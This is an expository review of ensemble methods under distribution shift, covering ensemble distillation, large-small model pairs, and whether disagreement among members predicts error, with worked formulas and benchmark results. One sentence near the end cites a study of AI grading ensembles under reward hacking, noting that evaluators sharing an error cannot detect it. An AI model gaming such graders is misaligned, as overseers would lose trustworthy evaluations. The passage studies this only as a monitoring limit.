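A single network could represent most of what the ensemble had learned. The researchers generated text with eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of the same size on this text and the original data. On text from the training distribution, its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for a model trained in the usual way. In this case, the usual training method limited the single network's performance more than its size did.

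In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) trained several networks separately and joined their internal features into one representation. This added little on the training distribution, but on new distributions it did substantially better than a network of the same total size trained in one run. They argue that nothing in a single run favors learning features that do not improve training performance, even if those features would be useful after a shift. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yang and colleagues (2025; a different Yang) later reached the same conclusion in an experiment with equal numbers of training steps.

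These models do better on shifted data than their performance on familiar data would predict, an advantage that Abe and colleagues looked for but did not find. Joining features may help because it keeps information that averaging the final predictions discards. But separate training doesn't always produce better features. In Hidayat's test with misleading backgrounds, a single network beat an ensemble of the same total size by 25.4 percentage points.

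Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, ask how the comparison changes as models grow. Suppose a model with N parameters has a loss of E + aN^(−α), where E is the loss that no model can avoid. If the training data stay the same, doubling the size lowers the loss by

a(1 − 2^(−α))N^(−α)

Averaging two models of size N instead lowers it by (c/2)N^(−γ), where c and γ describe how much the models disagree. In all the model families studied, γ was smaller than α. The gain from averaging therefore shrinks more slowly with N than the gain from doubling, and beyond some size averaging should give the larger gain.

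That size may be very large. The fitted exponents imply that the gain from averaging, divided by the gain from doubling, rises by only 13% to 35% each time the models become ten times larger. If averaging currently gained half as much as doubling, the models would have to grow about 200-fold for the gains to be equal at the fastest rate, and about 500,000-fold at the slowest. The required size is even larger if both options have the same training compute and the larger model uses some of it for more data.

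In the experiments on ordinary text, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model. But on specialised text such as music notation, chess games and formal proofs, the members could disagree several times as much, and some ensembles had a lower loss than the larger model. A shift in the test data can therefore make an ensemble better than a larger network by raising the variance that averaging removes.

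### Pairing a large network with a small one

An alternative to one large network or several equal ones is to combine networks of different sizes. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, pair a large image classifier with a much smaller "sidekick". For example, a network with 89 million parameters and 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet can be paired with one that has 9 million parameters and 79.7% accuracy. The small network adds only about 11% to the computation for each prediction.

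The method multiplies each network's logits by a weight and adds the results. Zhou and colleagues choose the two weights to minimise cross-entropy on validation data, which takes seconds once both networks have made their predictions. If the small network doesn't help, its weight can fall to zero. With equal weights, adding a very small network often gave worse predictions than using the large network alone.

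With learned weights, accuracy improved consistently when the small network added at least 10% to the computation. Results also improved on ImageNet-V2 and, by a related score, on images from unfamiliar wildlife cameras. The smallest networks did not improve accuracy and occasionally reduced it slightly. The main comparison was with the large network alone, so it does not show whether a single network with 10% to 20% more computation would have done as well.

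The two networks have different architectures, so combining them can reduce bias as well as variance. Their errors may also differ more than those of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network, which tend to stay similar. But the weights used to combine the networks still come from familiar data, so they could give the wrong network more influence if a cue reverses at test time, as with the calibrated ensembles of Kumar and colleagues.

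A small partner can also improve a network that already benefits from averaging. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned 32 copies of one large network on Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs, and averaged the weights of some of them. The averaged network was more accurate than a single fine-tuned one, and adding a small partner improved its accuracy further.

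## Does disagreement among the members show where they are wrong?

Disagreement among ensemble members shows where their predictions vary, but not errors they all share. We can measure it on new inputs without labels, which are often missing after a shift, so many researchers have hoped to use it to estimate error on the shifted data. This works only if bias and variance rise and fall together. On many shifted test sets, they do so closely enough for disagreement to rank models by accuracy. But if all members rely on the same misleading cue or extrapolate in the same wrong direction, they can agree almost perfectly and still be badly wrong.

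### Disagreement measures only the variance

Suppose each model outputs a single label. Let e be the models' average error rate, and let D be the disagreement rate, which is the share of inputs for which two independently trained models choose different labels. Under the Brier score, a correct label costs 0 and a wrong one costs 2, so the expected score is 2e. The variance is half the average squared distance between two models' predictions. This squared distance is 2 if their labels differ and 0 if they match, so the variance is simply D. Writing B for the squared bias, including label noise, we get

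2e = B + D

The disagreement rate equals the error rate only if the average squared bias equals the average variance. Suppose that for every input, 80% of training runs choose one label, 20% choose another, and one of the two is correct.

| Inputs where the majority label is correct | Disagreement rate | Squared bias | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32% | 0.14 | 23% |
| 80% | 32% | 0.32 | 32% |
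| 50% | 32% | 0.68 | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 1.04 | 68% |

A shift that moved the models from the second row to the last would more than double their error without changing how often they disagree.

The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues are a real example. Their mean error rate was 81% on sentences with subject and object swapped, but the formula implies that two of these models disagree on at most 31% of those sentences. On passive sentences, the mean error rate was 99%, and two models can disagree on at most 2%.

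### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Two networks that each have an error rate of 10% could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed that networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each is wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that this is nearly true even for networks trained on the same data with different seeds.

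They trained many versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For networks trained on separate halves of the training data, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate. For networks trained on the same data with different initial weights or data order, it was 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. By the formula above, the squared bias was between 0.8 and 1.6 times the variance.

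Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected error rate of one run equals the expected disagreement rate between two runs if the ensemble is calibrated for every class. For example, among the inputs that 70% of training runs label "dog", exactly 70% must be dogs. On these inputs, the probability that a random run chooses "dog" and is right is 0.7 × 0.7. The probability that two random runs both choose "dog" is also 0.7 × 0.7. Adding up these probabilities over all classes and vote shares shows that the chance that one run is right equals the chance that two runs agree. In the table, only the second row is calibrated.

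The theorem covers any test distribution, but the ensemble must be calibrated on that distribution. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the method circular. The gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate is at most the calibration error, but measuring that error on shifted data requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. They also found that deep ensembles are less well calibrated where their members disagree more, even on data like the training data. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

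Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem holds without an ensemble. If one network predicts (0.8, 0.2), two labels drawn at random from that prediction differ 32% of the time, which equals the error rate under the same calibration condition. The theorem therefore depends on whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, and retraining is only one way to produce them.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the equality on shifted data by training ResNet-50 networks on one PACS style and testing them on the others. With pretrained networks, it held approximately for nine of the twelve combinations. It failed for networks trained on photos and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for networks trained on sketches and tested on photos. They call these results preliminary. A user with only the unlabelled images could not have known which three combinations to distrust.

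Label noise can break the equality between disagreement and error without any shift. In Nikolaou's simulated task, even the best possible classifier has an error rate of 15%. Random forests trained on separate samples had an error rate of 15.4% but a disagreement rate of only 1.4%. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the two rates were much closer, at 27% and 30%. This classifier predicts the noisy label of a single training example, so two of them disagree with each other about as often as one disagrees with a noisy test label. A forest averages out most of the noise, so its disagreement reflects only the small error above the unavoidable 15%.

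### Bias and variance for individual inputs

If bias and variance also matched for each input, we could estimate the error of individual predictions. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured both terms for each test image in *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, using squared error on the predicted probabilities. For ImageNet, they trained 20 ResNet-50 networks with different initial weights and bootstrap samples. For correctly classified images, the squared bias was roughly proportional to the variance. Across four combinations of network and dataset, a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained at least 97.7% of the variation. The pattern was similar when only the seed changed, but very small networks did not show it.

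The main limitation is that the pattern holds only for correctly classified images, and without labels we do not know which images those are. For misclassified images, the squared bias was larger than the variance. Low variance can therefore mean that the models are right or that they agree on a wrong answer. High variance is more informative because the squared bias was almost never far below the variance, whether or not the image was classified correctly.

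Chen and colleagues explain the pattern partly by calibration, but calibration makes squared bias and variance match only on average over inputs with similar predictions. Suppose that on many inputs, 95% of the models choose one class and 5% choose the other, and the majority is right on 95% of these inputs. If each model gives its choice 99% probability, the squared bias is about 0.003 where the majority is right and 0.89 where it is wrong, while the variance is 0.046 in both cases. The squared bias is close to the variance only when averaged over these inputs, which gives about 0.048.

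The pattern also disappears for cross-entropy. In the earlier example of two models with confident but opposite predictions, greater confidence raised the variance from 1.61 to 2.76 nats. If each label is correct half the time, bias and label noise together stay at 0.69 nats. Chen and colleagues used ordinary test sets and mention shifted data only as a possible extension.

### Predicting accuracy on a shifted test set

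*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses disagreement without assuming that it equals the error. It starts from the linear relation that Abe and colleagues also observed between accuracy on familiar and shifted data. The paper found that agreement between pairs of networks usually follows a line too when this relation holds, and that for neural networks the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. We can therefore fit the agreement line without labels for the shifted data and use it to predict accuracy.

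Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of familiar inputs and 70% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 95% and 80%. Each additional percentage point of agreement on familiar inputs corresponds to two on shifted ones. The line through these two results gives a predicted accuracy of 76% on shifted inputs for a network with 93% accuracy on familiar ones.

This method tolerates some bias, as long as the shift changes agreement and accuracy in the same way. Without labels, users can check whether agreement falls on a line, but not whether accuracy falls on the same line. According to the paper, the pattern is not universal. In Colored MNIST, networks that relied only on colour would agree on every image before and after the shift, while their accuracy fell to 10%.

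Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested this method and nine others on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual accuracy. The correlation is 1 if a method ranks the models correctly and −1 if it reverses their order.

| Test set | Type of shift | Rank correlation for the agreement method |
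|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Re-collected photographs | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Corrupted images | 0.991 |
| PACS | New image style | 0.909 |
| Waterbirds | Water birds over land | 0.473 |
| DomainNet | New image style | 0.433 |
| TerraIncognita | New camera locations | 0.422 |
| CelebA | Blond men, rare in training | 0.162 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from other hospitals | −0.637 |

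The agreement method had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. But on Camelyon17 and CheXpert, the models it ranked highest tended to be the worst.

Yu and colleagues blame misleading cues for the failures on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert. In CelebA, most blond people in the training images are women, and models confidently classify blond men as not blond. To check whether the narrow test groups were the cause instead, they tested each object class in PACS separately, and the correlations stayed between 0.68 and 0.92. Misleading cues do not explain the result on Camelyon17, where the shift comes from how different hospitals collect their images.

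Even a correlation near 1 has limited use for someone who needs to know the error itself, because a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 30 percentage points would still rank the models perfectly. The benchmark also compares whole models, so it does not show whether disagreement identifies the individual inputs that a model gets wrong.

### How training determines disagreement

Young argues that disagreement among ensemble members depends more on how they were trained than on what the data leave uncertain, and analyses two opposite regimes.

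In the first regime, many models fit the training data exactly. In the linear example, the scale of the initial weights then sets the variance at a shifted input but leaves the bias unchanged. The variance is the right size only if the initial weights happen to have the same spread as the plausible true weights. Disagreement can still help rank inputs by likely error, since it grows as inputs move in directions that the training data do not cover.

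In the second regime, training has a single best solution and every member reaches it. In Young's example, a hidden coin flip determines the label for one kind of input. The available data contain only another kind of input, whose labels carry no information about the coin. A network trained on many such tasks, each with a new coin flip, learns to give each of the two labels a probability of 50%.

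Young trained eight small networks on a version in which the label matches the coin 90% of the time. The disagreement among their predictions, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Not knowing the coin contributed 0.368 nats of uncertainty about the label throughout. The disagreement almost disappeared because all the networks had learned to predict 50% for each label. Their average prediction still showed the uncertainty.

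Practical ensembles lie between these regimes, so Young's theorems do not prove that disagreement among their members is useless. But the theorems imply that comparing the amount of disagreement in two ensembles can be misleading if the ensembles differ in initial weights, regularisation or training time.

### Networks that extrapolate the same way

Networks can also agree because their architecture makes them continue a pattern in the same way. A network with ReLU units, the common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, is made up of linear pieces, so far from the training data it continues along a straight line. Suppose the correct answer is 1/r², and a network matches the value and slope of this curve at r = 1. If it continued in a straight line from there, it would predict −3 at r = 3, where the correct answer is 0.11. Other networks that fit the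 same curve well would make similar mistakes.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues tested ensembles on this function in *Exactness at Inference* (2026). At distances r beyond the training range, an ordinary ReLU ensemble had an error of 2.42 and a ratio of disagreement to error of 0.09. At new angles, a second ensemble, designed to compute r exactly, had an error of only 0.046 and a ratio of 1.85. No single conversion factor could estimate error from disagreement in both cases.

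Rocha and colleagues define the ratio only as "disagreement over error", and it does not seem to be the average disagreement divided by the average error. For another experiment, with a wave-shaped function, they report an average disagreement of 0.78, an average error of 4.43 and a ratio of 0.23, but 0.78 divided by 4.43 is 0.18. The value of 0.09 is therefore best read as showing that the networks disagreed far less than they erred. The wave experiment also supports this, since the correct answers never exceed 1 in size and the errors averaged more than 4.

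### Choosing which predictions to check

Disagreement might still help people decide which predictions to check first, even if it cannot measure the error rate. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, compared two ways of ordering an ensemble's predictions for review. One used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between members, and the other used the entropy of their average prediction. The study was motivated by deepfake detection, but it used simulated data and no trained detectors.

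In the simulation, each member's log-odds are the sum of a signal pointing to the correct label, an ambiguity that all members share, and the member's own noise. In 40% of cases, which represent shifted data, the standard deviation of that noise is one to six times as large as in the others. Bernardino and Aparicio tried eight ensemble sizes, from 3 to 50 members, with five noise ratios, and repeated each of the 40 combinations 200 times. The ensemble gave the same labels under both orderings.

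When reviewers could check 10% of the predictions, they found fewer errors in all 40 combinations if they ordered the predictions by disagreement. The difference ranged from 13 to 65 percentage points. With the largest noise ratio, the difference grew from 13 points with 3 members to 57 points with 50 members.

The entropy of the average prediction includes both the members' disagreement, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and their own uncertainty, so ranking cases by disagreement alone ignores the members' own uncertainty. Two models that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have a divergence of 0.102, and their average prediction has an entropy of 0.611. Two models that both predict (0.5, 0.5) have a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 0.693. Ranking by disagreement would put the first pair's case ahead for review, even though the second pair's prediction is no better than a coin toss.

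Disagreement is probably less useful in larger ensembles, because averaging removes the members' own noise and leaves errors that come mostly from the ambiguity they share. Bernardino and Aparicio prove a bound on how much the spread among members can change the probability of error once the average prediction is known. With their settings and the largest noise ratio, the bound falls from 97 percentage points with 3 members to 6 percentage points with 50. The proof is for averaged log-odds, but the simulations averaged probabilities.

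The simulated errors are most common when the average prediction is close to 50%, which favours ranking cases by entropy. After a misleading cue reverses, the members might all be confident and wrong, and ranking by either entropy or disagreement would miss those errors.

*Wrong Together* (2026) studies models that simulate how people in different countries respond to questions. It used disagreement among the simulators, and separately entropy, to detect invalid estimates of contrasts (differences between responses). Given one invalid and one valid estimate, disagreement identified the invalid one about 87% of the time, compared with 65% for entropy. Disagreement was less accurate for the levels of the responses themselves. About 58% of the error variance was common to all the simulators, and 65% of this common part was the same in every country. An error that is the same on both sides of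 a comparison cancels out, so a larger share of the remaining error is specific to individual simulators and can be detected through disagreement.

### What low and high disagreement imply

High disagreement proves that some members are wrong, whatever the shift. Two different labels cannot both be correct, so if two models disagree on 30% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 15%. For numerical predictions, the members' average squared error is at least as large as their ambiguity. The ensemble may still be right, as in the example of the brown dog on grass, where both models were wrong in different ways and their average was correct, so high disagreement is a reason to average the models and to check the result.

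Low disagreement implies only that adding more members of the same kind would change little. It puts no upper limit on the error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for groups of AI models that grade answers, whose scores cannot reveal a shared error without outside information or further assumptions. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a consistency check can prove that models share some errors, but it cannot identify which of the claims they agree on are false.

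A stricter test is to search for a model that disagrees instead of relying on chance disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes Detectron, a method that trains a "critic" to disagree with the deployed model on unlabelled shifted data. If the critic disagrees much more often than would be expected on familiar data, Detectron reports a harmful shift.

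In the linear example, every model trained with weight decay predicts 1 at the input (1, 2), where the correct answer is 3. A critic that fits the training example could still have any value for its second weight, so it could disagree with those models and show how little the data determine the prediction there. But if the correct answer at the training input (1, 0) changes from 1 to −1, every model that fits the training data still predicts 1 there, so the critic cannot disagree with the others.

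We need labels from the shifted distribution to find errors on which the members agree, though a small number of labels may be enough. If we label 100 random inputs on which the members agree and find no mistakes, we can be 95% confident that they are wrong on less than about 3% of such inputs.
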